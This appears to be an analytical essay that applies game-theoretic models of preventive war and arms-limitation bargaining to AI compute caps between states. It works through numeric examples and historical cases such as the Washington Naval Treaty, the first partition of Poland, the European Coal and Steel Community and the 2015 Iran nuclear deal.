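Mountain passes, river banks and fortified borders are the obvious places to look for such jumps, and Fearon mentions the Golan Heights. Czechoslovakia lost most of its border fortifications at Munich, and six months later Germany occupied Prague without a fight. A state facing such a jump doesn't always choose war. Czechoslovakia, for example, gave up the fortifications because its allies had made it clear that it would have to fight alone.

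Money could prevent the war over the river. State 2 would need a payment of 1.65 to be as well off as if it had fought, and state 1 would gain 2.65 from crossing peacefully instead of fighting. But 1.65 is more than the whole territory yields in one period, so state 1 would have to pay with something else or borrow. In *Bargaining and War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) show that war never happens if states can make unlimited payments to each other, even when power is shifting and nobody can commit to future behaviour. They also point out that banks may not lend for this, because nobody can force a sovereign state to repay.

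Their main criticism is that the theory can explain almost anything. It can account for peace if we assume that the odds change smoothly and for war if we assume that they jump, and nobody has a theory of what causes the jumps. The criticism seems right, and it matters a good deal when applying the model to a technology whose military effects are still unknown.

### When one state cares less about the future

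Fearon gave both states the same discount factor. Chadefaux showed that peace can fail if their discount factors differ, even if the odds change smoothly. Proposition 3 of his article covers a two-period version of the territory game. In that version, a peaceful equilibrium exists only if some first-period division gives each state at least what it would get from war, given its own discount factor and the division's effect on the second period.

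Suppose the declining state holds 0.75 of the territory, which gives it a 0.6 chance of winning a war. If it keeps only 0.70, its chance next period falls to 0.45, and if it keeps only 0.65, its chance falls to 0.3. Each side loses 0.05 by fighting. The declining state values both periods equally and makes the offers, so in the second period it can claim a share equal to its chance of winning plus 0.05.

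| Declining state keeps | Its odds in period 2 | Declining state's total (war: 1.15) | Patient rising state's total (war: 0.75) | Total for a rising state that ignores period 2 (war: 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

If the rising state is as patient as its rival, it accepts 0.30 of the land now because it expects to have 0.50 in the second period. Both states then do better than they would by fighting. A rising state that ignores the second period wants at least 0.35 immediately. The declining state would rather fight than accept this, because it would be left with 0.65 now and a total of 1.00 over both periods.

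The war happens because the declining state cares about the future and the rising state doesn't. If both states ignored the second period, they would accept any division that left the declining state between 0.55 and 0.65. An impatient declining state could also reach a deal with a patient rising one. The gap in patience has to be large in this example, since peace is possible as long as the rising state values the second period at 0.27 of the first or more (assuming the odds change evenly between the rows of the table). A longer horizon, a steeper p or a smaller cost of war could reduce the gap needed.

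Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the riskiest pair. He also warns that nobody can observe discount rates directly. It seems unwise to put much weight on this prediction.

The proposition's broader point is more useful. When the source of power is also a source of income, the rising state may be unwilling to make the concession that would reassure the declining state, because it would lose too much. His example is China, which he thinks might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

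### Which case fits AI compute?

Like territory, AI chips are valuable in themselves. The data centres that make a state more powerful also earn money by running AI models for paying customers. A state that gives up compute therefore loses income as well as power, so the simpler no-war result does not carry over directly.

In the oilfield example from the previous section, the rising state gained the same 0.2 from any cap that kept the peace. Suppose its build-up would also earn it 0.4 in income, in proportion to how much of the build-up it completes, and that a war would leave this income untouched. A cap that lets its odds of winning reach 0.6 instead of 0.7 stops the last quarter of the build-up. The rising state loses 0.1 in income, which is less than the 0.2 it gains, so it would still accept the cap. Under a complete freeze it would give up all 0.4, so it would rather fight. War would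 probably destroy some of the income too, which would make tighter caps acceptable, but the rising state would still prefer looser ones.

A cap is also more wasteful than a transfer of land, because a province still produces food after it changes hands, while chips that are never built earn nothing. This is a reason to consider transferring compute between states, or sharing it, before limiting the total, and also a reason to limit particular uses. If two states could restrict large training runs but leave the same chips free to serve customers, they would keep most of the income, and compute would be more like the cannon in Chadefaux's first model. How well this works depends on how much power comes from training new models and how much from running many copies of existing ones.

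Engineers' knowledge is harder to hand over than chips, though Baliga and Sjöström note that a state could let its engineers train a rival's. If the state can't do that and can compensate its rival only out of current output, war becomes possible even when both sides know everything about each other.

Compute also differs from land in ways that the model leaves out. The amount of land is fixed, so one state's gain is the other's loss, but both states can build data centres at the same time. Chips go out of date within a few years, so an advantage in chips fades unless the state keeps buying more. Both differences probably make a lead in compute easier to reverse than the loss of a province, unless the lead helps the leading state pull further ahead.

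Whether compute is closer to offence or defence dominance depends on the slope, meaning how sharply a lead in compute changes the odds of winning. If AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems, a small lead near equality could turn into a large one, as it does with a slope of 2. If followers can copy leaders easily, a small lead changes the odds very little, and two states with unequal amounts of compute could both accept the division. Nobody knows the slope, and it may differ between cyber operations and conventional war, for example.

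In the model, a capability threshold works like a river. Suppose that at some level of compute a state could train a system that disables its rival's defences or does most AI research without human help. If both states knew exactly where that level was, and much of the military balance depended on reaching it, the odds of winning a war would jump there. A state about to be overtaken might then fight, or try to sabotage its rival's data centres, over an increase in compute that looked trivial. The faster the rival could turn new chips into a working system, the smaller the jump the state would tolerate, because it would have less time under the old division of compute before it faced the new odds.

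Uncertainty about where the threshold lies makes the expected odds rise more gradually. In the river example, suppose the far bank is equally likely to start anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6. Each small step then has only a small chance of crossing, so a slice can again be small enough to accept. State 2 would accept a step of about 0.008, which has an 8% chance of taking state 1 across. This avoids an early war, but the weaker state takes a series of small risks until one of them goes wrong.

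Beliefs can also create a jump. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with the idea that leaders may not think in smooth probabilities. They may believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more. A government that believes the first state to build a particular AI system will dominate all others would behave as if p had a jump, even if the system's real effect turned out to be modest. If a rival could cross the same threshold a few months later, the advantage would be brief and the case for fighting over it much weaker.

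Whether a known threshold leads to war depends partly on what the war would cost. In the river example, where holding everything forever is worth 10, the states fight if war costs each of them less than 1. Between 1 and 3.5, state 1 no longer finds war worthwhile but state 2 would still fight to stop a crossing, so both stay where they are. A cap just below the threshold would be easiest to agree on in this range, because it would only write down what both sides already prefer to do. Above 3.5, state 2 would not fight even to stop the crossing, so state 1 could cross and then take everything. Nuclear-armed rivals may well be in this last range if their only response is all-out war. They would be in a lower one if they had a less costly response that still worked, such as disabling a few data centres.

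## What would persuade a rising state to give up future strength?

A cap can prevent a preventive war only if the rising state signs it. A rising state that expects no attack puts off dividing the good because it expects better terms later. It has the same reason to put off signing a cap, which would take those better terms away. The declining state therefore has to offer something in return for the signature.

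### The price of a freeze

In the two-period example, if nobody fights and each division matches the odds of winning a war, the rising state gets 0.3 of the good and then 0.7 by waiting, for a total of 1.0. Under a freeze it gets 0.3 in each period, for a total of 0.6, so it would need another 0.4 to sign. The declining state could provide this by giving it 0.7 in the first period instead of 0.3.

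The freeze raises the declining state's total from 1.0 to 1.4, but the payment brings it back to 1.0. The payment is a pure transfer, so neither government gains from the deal, and even a tiny cost of arranging it would be a reason not to make it.

A freeze becomes worth buying when it avoids a cost. Suppose the build-up would cost the rising state 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 to that state, and the least it would accept for a freeze falls to 0.3. The declining state would still pay up to 0.4, so the two have 0.1 to share. Monitoring must be paid for out of that 0.1, so if inspectors, records and equipment cost the two governments more than 0.1 in total, they do better without a deal.

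A looser cap requires less compensation but also saves less. If half the build-up costs half as much as the full build-up, a cap that lets the odds rise to 0.5 requires compensation of 0.15 and saves only 0.05. Monitoring the cap may cost as much as monitoring a freeze.

A freeze may also remove the risk of an unintended war. Suppose that leaving the dispute open carries a 10% chance of such a war in the second period, and that the war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.05 less to each side. The least the rising state would accept falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the most the declining state would offer rises to 0.45, and the amount to share doubles to 0.2. For nuclear-armed rivals, the benefit of avoiding this risk could easily be larger than the cost of the weapons, but it is much harder to estimate.

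A deal also depends on how patient each state is. Before counting any savings, a rising state that values the second period at 0.8 of the first would accept a freeze in return for 0.32, while a fully patient rival would give up to 0.4. If their patience is reversed, the rising state wants 0.4 and its rival offers at most 0.32, so a deal needs savings of at least 0.08 from elsewhere.

### How a threat changes the price

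The argument so far assumes that the declining state will not fight. If war costs it only 0.1, it gets 1.3 from fighting, compared with 1.0 from letting each division follow the odds, so its threat to attack is credible. The rising state gets 0.5 from war and 0.6 from a freeze, so it accepts the freeze without any payment. Depending on how well it bargains, it could still receive up to 0.1 for signing, or might have to pay up to 0.1.

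If war costs the declining state more than 0.4, its threat to fight is not credible, and it must compensate the rising state in full. The required compensation therefore jumps when the cost of war passes 0.4.

In practice the change is probably more gradual, since neither government knows exactly how much war would hurt the other. If the rising state thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival would attack, waiting is worth 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 to it, again leaving out the cost of the build-up. It would then accept a freeze in return for 0.275 instead of 0.4.

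Threats short of war can also reduce the concessions needed to persuade a rising state. In the example, if the build-up costs 0.1 and sanctions would cost the rising state another 0.3, it has nothing left to gain from growing. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that American sanctions have worked roughly this way since the late 1970s. They rarely halted a nuclear weapons programme already under way but deterred other states from starting one. States that would suffer badly from sanctions tend not to start a programme, so the states that are sanctioned are mostly those that can bear them.

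A threat of sanctions also has to be credible. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, and they no longer prevent anything once its rival has finished building. The article partly credits laws passed by Congress, which made it harder for a president to back down.

### Paying a state that has already stopped

The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. Suppose it promises to hand over the 0.4 in the second period in exchange for the freeze. By then the freeze has kept the rising state's odds at 0.3. The rising state can't win more than those odds allow, so the declining state has no reason to keep its promise. A rising state that expects this will want the 0.4 in the first period, before it has given up any strength.

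In the two-period example, the buyer can compensate the rising state in the first period because it holds 0.7 of that period's good and needs to give up only 0.4. A longer horizon makes this much harder. Suppose the build-up would permanently raise the rising state's odds from 0.3 to 0.7, starting next period, and that both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. The rising state would then gain 0.4 in every later period, which is worth 3.6 today. The buyer has only 0.7 to give in the first period, so it would have to borrow the rest or find a third party to contribute.

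The alternative is to compensate the rising state in instalments and keep the freeze reversible, so that the rising state can resume its build-up if the instalments stop. The other state would prefer to see factories demolished, but its promise to continue the instalments is believable only if the rising state can rebuild.

### Spaniel's theory of butter for bombs

In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), Spaniel recalls that he first set out to prove that such deals must fail. In 2009 he had watched Barack Obama urge Iran to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for concessions. He reasoned that strong states make concessions only to states with power, so a state that gave up its weapons programme would soon get nothing. When he modelled the problem, he found instead that such deals can work.

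Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, the book's third chapter, studies a game with no final period in which a state can pay to shift the balance of power in its favour. There are three possible results:

- If the threat of preventive war is credible, the rising state doesn't build and gets no concessions.
- If building costs too much, it doesn't build and again gets no concessions.
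- Between these cases, the declining state immediately offers concessions that reflect what the weapons would be worth, and the rising state accepts.

The oilfield example shows how the instalments hold together. Let k be the one-time cost of the build-up, d the discount factor and y the share of the good that the rising state receives in each period under the deal. The good yields 1 unit per period forever. If the rising state keeps to the deal, it gets y/(1 − d) in total. If it takes one more instalment while it starts to build, it gets y + d × 0.7/(1 − d) − k. The two are equal when

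y = 0.7 − k × (1 − d)/d

With d = 0.9 and k = 1, the rising state's share is about 0.59, nearly as much as it would get with the finished weapons and about twice what its present odds would give it. It keeps to the deal because building would cost more than the extra 0.11 per period is worth. The declining state keeps conceding this share because it would otherwise face a stronger rival. Over all periods, the deal is worth 4.11 to the declining state, compared with 3.4 if it lets the build-up go ahead.

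In the table, war would cost the declining state more than 3.6, so it would not attack to stop the build-up.

| Cost of the build-up | Share needed to stop it | Declining state's total if it pays | Declining state's total if it doesn't | What happens | Rising state's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.40 | It builds | 6.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 3.44 | 3.40 | Deal | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 4.11 | 3.40 | Deal | 5.89 |
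| 2 | 0.48 | 5.22 | 3.40 | Deal | 4.78 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 7.00 | 7.00 | No build-up, no payment | 3.00 |

The rising state does better when the build-up costs 0.4 than when it costs 0.3. At 0.3 it would demand so much that its rival prefers to let it build. At 0.4 it demands slightly less, its rival accepts, and it spends nothing on building. Spaniel (2016) notes in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the summary of a talk that preceded the book, that international efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive can leave both sides better off, including the state that wanted them. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) says the cost must be "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive".

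The range of possible deals also depends on how soon the buyer notices that construction has started. If the buyer notices in time to withhold that period's instalment, the rising state gains less by cheating, and at k = 1 a share of 0.56 is enough. A deal is then possible even if building costs almost nothing. The model in the book's third chapter leaves out secret programmes, which are the obvious danger to such a deal.

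### Why some states build anyway

If these deals save both sides money, it is strange that any state has built nuclear weapons. In the same talk, Spaniel gave two main reasons why deals fail, one of which is the buyer's commitment problem. A state that expects to lose the ability to build weapons will not trust its rival to pay in instalments, because the rival will stop paying once the state can no longer build them.

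The same thing can happen if the rising state keeps its engineers and factories but expects a credible threat of attack later. Suppose war would cost the declining state 5 today but only 2 from the next period onwards, perhaps because its army is exhausted now and will recover. Its threat to attack is not credible today but will be in the next period, and from then on it will offer nothing in return for restraint. If the rising state accepts a freeze, it can get at most the whole good now and 0.3 in every later period, for a total of 3.7. If it builds at once at a cost of 1, it gets 5.6. So it builds, even though a binding promise of instalments would have been better for both governments.

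Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, applies this argument to the Soviet Union. After the Second World War, the United States was too worn out to threaten a preventive war credibly. Soviet leaders worried that it might do so a few years later, and Spaniel argues that this led them to build the bomb they tested in 1949. The explanation is plausible, but Stalin had other reasons to want a bomb, and it is hard to tell from one case how much this worry mattered.

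Spaniel's other reason is that the buyer may not know how much the build-up would cost its rival. Suppose the buyer thinks a cost of 1 and a cost of 2 are equally likely. Offering a share of 0.59 would satisfy the rival in either case and leave the buyer with 4.11. Offering 0.48 would satisfy the rival only if the cost is 2, and the buyer would then have 5.22. If the cost is 1, the rival would take one instalment and build, leaving the buyer with 3.22. The lower offer gives the buyer 4.22 on average, so the buyer makes it and accepts an even chance that its rival arms.

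### Payments that make the rising state stronger

The state seeking the freeze also has to choose what to offer in return. If it offers territory, advanced machinery or anything else that generates power, the compensation partly undoes the freeze.

Suppose that each 0.1 the buyer hands over in the first period also raises the rising state's later odds by 0.1. In the two-period example, a transfer of 0.2 is then enough to get the rising state to sign, since it gains 0.2 now and another 0.2 in the second period. But its odds have risen from 0.3 to 0.5, which is half of the shift that the freeze was supposed to prevent. In a longer game, the rising state can then use its added strength to demand more, and each further transfer makes it stronger again. The same process occurs in Fearon's territory model, where the transfers are slices of territory.

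If a concession would shift power far enough and fast enough, the state making it may prefer to fight instead, as in the river example. The same problem applies to proposals to sell the other side better chips in exchange for a limit on compute.

Few payments add nothing to the receiving state's military strength. Chadefaux points out that money can buy weapons as well as consumer goods. But some payments add much less than others. Diplomatic recognition, a concession in a fishing dispute or regular deliveries of food are probably safer than land or machine tools. Goods that the receiving state uses up also suit payment by instalments, because it has little left if the buyer stops paying.

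### Holding out for a better deal

Bas and Coe focus on a different saving, the cost of conflict. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), they argue that a deal to stop a nuclear weapons programme is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one. An early version of the model appears in Coe's doctoral dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012). Building weapons costs nothing in that version, so a deal can save only the cost of conflict. If a state would have let its rival arm without conflict, a payment is again a pure transfer.

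Without a deal, the outcome depends on what the declining state can learn. In the 2012 version, a weapons programme has to complete two stages, each with some chance of success per period. The declining state occasionally finds out which stage the programme has reached. Otherwise it has to guess from how long it has gone without news.

If the rival's programme has a 30% chance per period of mastering the first stage and a 10% chance of mastering the second, then after five periods with no news of a weapon the declining state is 77% sure that the programme has reached the second stage. After ten periods it is 94% sure. If the chances are instead 30% and 50%, it never becomes more than about 43% sure, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a weapon already.

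The declining state waits until the rising state seems close to a weapon and then attacks. By chance, the rising state may finish the weapon before it is attacked. Coe's dissertation compares this outcome with the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949. Also by chance, the declining state may attack a programme that has made little progress.

Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. A programme in between is probably too advanced for sanctions to hold back but not yet dangerous enough to justify a war, so neither threat would enforce a deal. They report that the historical record of deals supports these predictions.

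A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, even though it is backed by the threat of harsher punishment. A state that expects a late deal will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. Coe's dissertation suggests that some states invest in a weapons programme as much to get better terms for giving it up as to get the weapons.

In the oilfield example, the prospect of a better offer later can lead the rising state to refuse a deal now. Suppose the declining state offers it a share of 0.5 in every period if it stops now, which is worth 5.0 in total. If the rising state instead carries on for three periods with a share of 0.3, it expects an offer of 0.65 in every period after that. Waiting is then worth 5.55 rather than 5.0, so it refuses.

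The declining state could raise its early offer to 0.555, but it would then give up exactly as much as under the late deal. Both sides already expect the late deal to prevent a war, so the declining state would gain nothing from an early one.

A rising state that would otherwise wait for a better offer may settle now if there is a real chance that waiting will bring an attack instead. Suppose that war after three periods would be worth 2 to it. If it puts the chance of attack at that point above about one in six, it accepts 0.5 now. The declining state would like to announce that it will never make a late offer, but the announcement is hard to believe because, when the time comes, it will prefer a generous deal to a war. A rising state with half-built data centres could reason in the same way about a limit on compute.

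Coe's dissertation argues that false signals about a programme's progress make deals harder to reach, because the declining state needs reliable intelligence to enforce them.

### Conceding to one rival in front of another

So far the rising state has had one rival, but a state that limits its forces to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against the others. Chadefaux gives a simple three-state model in which this leads to war in the appendix to his article.

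State B sits between states A and C and disputes a separate territory with each. A and C have no dispute with each other and cannot form alliances. In each of two periods, A makes an offer to B, and then B makes an offer to C. Land generates power, so whatever B wins or loses against C changes its odds against A in the next period. C is declining relative to B and will attack unless B leaves it enough land now.

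Proposition 4 compares three values of A's chance of beating B in the second period. Call this chance S if B has settled with C, W if B has fought C and won, and L if B has fought C and lost. Let q be B's chance of winning a war against C today, cB and cC the costs of that war to each side, and d the common discount factor. War between B and C occurs whenever

S > q × W + (1 − q) × L + (cB + cC)/d

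B provokes a war with C if a settlement would leave it weaker against A than a war with C would on average, and the difference exceeds the combined cost of that war divided by the discount factor. The cost is divided by the discount factor because the loss against A comes a period later. The condition cannot hold if B is certain to lose to C, because any settlement leaves B with at least as much land as defeat would.

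Suppose B would beat C with probability 0.7 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, war costs each of them 0.05, and d = 1. To keep C from fighting, B has to leave it half of their disputed territory in the first period. Suppose also that A's chance of beating B in the second period would be 0.5 after this settlement, 0.2 if B had conquered C and 0.8 if B had lost. If B fights C, A's average chance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Adding the combined war costs of 0.1 gives 0.48, which is less than 0.5, so B fights.

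Without A, B would gain 0.1 by settling, because it makes the offers and so keeps what both sides save by not fighting. With A present, B also loses 0.12 in its bargain with A if it settles. B therefore goes to war, which leaves it 0.02 better off than settling.

If A could pay B to settle with C, A and B would both be better off and C would be no worse off. The settlement is worth 0.12 to A, which would then face a weaker B, and B needs only 0.02 to prefer settling. Chadefaux's model rules out such a payment because its states bargain only in pairs. He calls this setup restrictive and unrealistic, and says he wants only to show how a third state can become an obstacle.

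He expects the obstacle to grow with the number of rivals, since one concession weakens B against all of them. A cap on compute would likewise weaken a state against all its rivals unless the other states with large data centres joined it. Even then, each government would have to persuade the others that it was not secretly keeping more than its share.

### Leaders, successors and the price at home

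Compensation that is enough for a country as a whole may not be enough for its leaders. Chadefaux notes that territory and weapons often have religious or ideological value beyond their military use, so a leader who concedes them can face punishment at home. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement in London that many right-wing politicians and the army regarded as treason. The whole country benefits from a cap, but its leader may bear much of the risk, so the leader can require much more compensation than the models suggest.

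Leaders also cannot bind their successors. Chadefaux worried about later governments in the rising state, but the buyer's later governments matter just as much to a state that depends on instalments. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that the United States must ensure that countries receive the benefits it promises them for restraining their nuclear programmes. It recommended closer consultation between Congress and the executive branch to reduce the risk that later sanctions would break a deal and damage American credibility.

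A reversible freeze gives the rising state some protection against a change of government in the buyer state. In the oilfield example with a build-up cost of 1, the deal is worth 5.89 to the rising state. If a new government in the buyer state stops paying, the rising state can then build and still get 5.6, but it gets only 3.0 if it has destroyed its ability to build. Reversibility also puts the buyer at risk, because a new government in the rising state can take an instalment and resume building.

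Chadefaux compares bargaining over power to governments giving an independent central bank control of interest rates, which makes it harder for them to break a promise of low inflation. States could also rely on an outside body, for example by having it hold the buyer's payment and release it as inspectors confirm each stage of a freeze. This would protect the rising state if the buyer changed its mind, but the buyer would still need a way to respond if the rising state expelled the inspectors.

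## How have past bargains over ships, steel, territory and nuclear programmes turned out?

Governments bargained over the sources of power long before anyone modelled it. Chadefaux lists more than a dozen examples, from demilitarised border zones to the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. He gives most space to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the first partition of Poland in 1772 and the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, reached four years after his article, fits his definition as well as any of them. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the plants it had limited.

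### The Washington Naval Treaty

Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy, but the United States was about to overtake it. In 1919 President Wilson proposed more than 50 new first-line ships, enough to put the American fleet ahead, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history on a US Navy site (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022). Japan was also building quickly. Edward House, Wilson's adviser, wrote that July that relations with Britain were starting to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war.

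In February 1922 five powers agreed to cap their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The figures below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Country | Capital ships it could keep at first | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
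| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The three largest navies had six months to strip their surplus ships of guns and ammunition, and another year to sink them or break them up. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. Chadefaux counts 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones destroyed under the treaty, and thinks its main purpose was to slow the fast-growing American navy. In terms of the two-period example, the rising state accepted a cap at equality even though it could have grown well past that point.

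Each government got the others' restraint and saved the cost of building ships, and no money changed hands. Japan had to accept a tonnage limit three-fifths that of the United States or Britain, but it also got a freeze on new bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, though Hawaii and Singapore fell outside the freeze. Somogyi and Blanton say Japan bitterly opposed the freeze, which also covered Japanese islands such as Formosa. But Japan probably gained more from it than it lost, because it left the American fleet without a strong base near Japan.

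The treaty's largest gap was that it did not limit the number of smaller warships. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to patrol its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. The argument became so heated that the negotiators gave up on a limit and capped only the size of each ship, at 10,000 tons, and its guns, at 8 inches. Navies soon treated those maximums as the standard design for a cruiser.

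Competition then moved into cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed because France and Italy stayed away and the others could not agree on how much tonnage each could have in these smaller ships. That September Robert Vansittart, who ran the American department of the British Foreign Office, wrote that war with the United States was not "unthinkable". Chadefaux quotes the remark to show how tense the rivalry was, and its date, five years after the treaty, suggests that capping battleships had not ended it. The powers closed most of the gap in the treaty only in 1930, when they set tonnage limits for all three types of ship, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* describes.

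The carrier limits in the 1922 treaty pushed navies towards a newer weapon. Most navies had filled their battleship allowance but used little of their carrier allowance, and the treaty let each of them convert two surplus hulls into large carriers. The United States built *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan built *Akagi* and *Kaga*, two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Few admirals in 1922 expected carriers to matter more than battleships. A cap on today's most important source of power can speed up work on its replacement.

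Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving formal notice on 29 December 1934. It had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and wanted naval parity, as EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* recounts. The treaty required two years' notice, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, where the treaty had allowed 35,000. The notice period gave the other signatories time to prepare, but Somogyi and Blanton note that the American and British navies were slow to build up their carriers even after Japan had left.

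It is hard to credit the treaty with keeping the peace between Britain and the United States. Somogyi and Blanton explain it mainly by the need to save money. France and Italy had war damage to repair, the American economy had fallen into a deep recession, and voters in all the democracies were tired of arms spending. Congress might never have paid for Wilson's fleet, so the United States may have given up strength it would not have had anyway. Chadefaux rightly warns against playing down a rivalry merely because it did not end in war, but the budget explanation needs fewer assumptions. Both explanations could be true, since a deal that saves money is easier to reach than one that only shifts power.

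Japan is the better test because it eventually fought the United States. The naval limits held for more than a decade while Japan's leaders thought the terms tolerable. Once they wanted a larger navy than the ratio allowed, they could legally withdraw, and the cap had not reduced Japan's shipbuilding capacity.

### The first partition of Poland

Chadefaux also looks for bargains over the deeper sources of strength that produce warships. In 1769 Russia, then at war with the Ottoman Empire, overran Moldavia and Wallachia on Austria's eastern border. Kaunitz, the Austrian foreign minister, declared that Austria could not stand by while Russia's victories destroyed the balance of power. The historian Herbert Kaplan, on whom Chadefaux relies, thought war was inevitable if Russia kept pressing its advantage.

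Russia turned to Poland, which was in political turmoil, to compensate Austria. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided nearly a third of Poland's land among themselves. Russia returned Moldavia and Wallachia to Ottoman control two years later.

Here the partners kept the odds steady by strengthening the declining state as well, rather than by capping the rising one. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined resources. A rising state with 40 units facing a rival with 60 has a 40% chance. If it conquers 20 units from a third state, its chance rises to 50%, and its rival needs another 30 units to bring it back to 40%. In this simple case the larger state has to receive more than the conqueror took, and someone has to supply those resources.

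Poland supplied the compensation and had no say. This kind of compensation needs a third country too weak to refuse, and it can continue only until that country runs out of land. Russia and Prussia took more of Poland in 1793, and in 1795 they and Austria divided what was left. The first partition solved a commitment problem for Austria, but Poland's position was closer to that of the weaker state in Fearon's territory model, which loses its land piece by piece.

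Chadefaux's account probably explains why Austria did not fight Russia, but Austria was also still short of money after the Seven Years' War. Frederick II of Prussia had wanted the Polish land between Brandenburg and East Prussia for decades, so greed may have mattered as much as fear. The arrangement did not keep all three partners at peace for long, as Prussia and Austria went to war in 1778 over Austria's attempt to gain land in Bavaria.

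### The European Coal and Steel Community

By 1950 West Germany's industry was recovering quickly, and France had fought Germany three times in eighty years. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel, which armies needed in huge quantities, under a common High Authority in an organisation that other countries could join. He said the aim was to make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany in signing the treaty in 1951.

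In Chadefaux's reading, the founders of the European Coal and Steel Community had learned from the 1930s, when arms control had either failed to happen or failed to stop Germany's rise, so they regulated the inputs to weapons instead. The High Authority could fine members that broke the rules, but it had no force of its own to enforce the fines. He argues that monitoring was still useful because it would have given France early warning if Germany diverted steel to rearmament, and because the rules were detailed enough that nobody could pass off a long-running breach as an accident.

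The European Coal and Steel Community let West Germany keep growing, provided its neighbours could see what it did with the growth, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had tried to hold German output down after 1918. This avoids much of the difficulty of bargaining over resources that are valuable in themselves, because a factory under joint supervision still earns money. West Germany also escaped Allied controls on its steel industry and gained nearly equal standing with France, while France gained secure access to German coal.

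The European Coal and Steel Community did not cover armies or other industries. The French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army in 1954, and West Germany joined NATO the next year and began to rearm. Coal also became less important as Europe switched to oil. The treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, by which time the European Union had taken over the community's work.

France and Germany have not fought since 1945, but other facts explain that better than the High Authority does. American, British and French troops stayed in West Germany, Germany was divided, and both governments feared the Soviet Union more than each other. Chadefaux concedes that the founders also wanted a trading zone that worked somewhat like a cartel, but points out that they chose coal and steel rather than farming and aimed the first proposal at France and Germany. That is good evidence of what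 they intended, but weak evidence that France and Germany would otherwise have fought.

The European Coal and Steel Community seems to have made it easier for French governments to accept Germany's recovery, which they had tried to restrain for several years after the Second World War. If so, it mainly prevented a long quarrel over German industry, which would have been damaging even without another war.

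### Iran's nuclear agreement of 2015

The agreement with Iran capped the material and machines that could produce a bomb. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China:

- It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100.
- It kept no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg.
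- It enriched uranium to no more than 3.67%. Power stations use fuel enriched to a few per cent, and bombs need about 90%.
- It let inspectors monitor the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops.

The main purpose of the Iran nuclear deal was to give other governments more time to respond to a breakout. A breakout is a secret or sudden violation of a cap, meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. American officials estimated that before the deal Iran would have needed two or three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and that under the deal it would need at least a year. That year was the other governments' response window, the time between detecting a breakout and the point at which it became decisive.

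The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not cover its ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The limit on centrifuges was due to lapse after ten years and the limit on the uranium stock after fifteen. Iran kept its engineers and several thousand working centrifuges, so it could reverse the freeze. Going by the models of concessions made in stages, this protected Iran if the other parties stopped honouring the deal.

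President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and began to restore sanctions. Until then, international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but their companies would not risk American penalties to trade with Iran. Iran waited a year and then gradually began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which is most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in a week or two.

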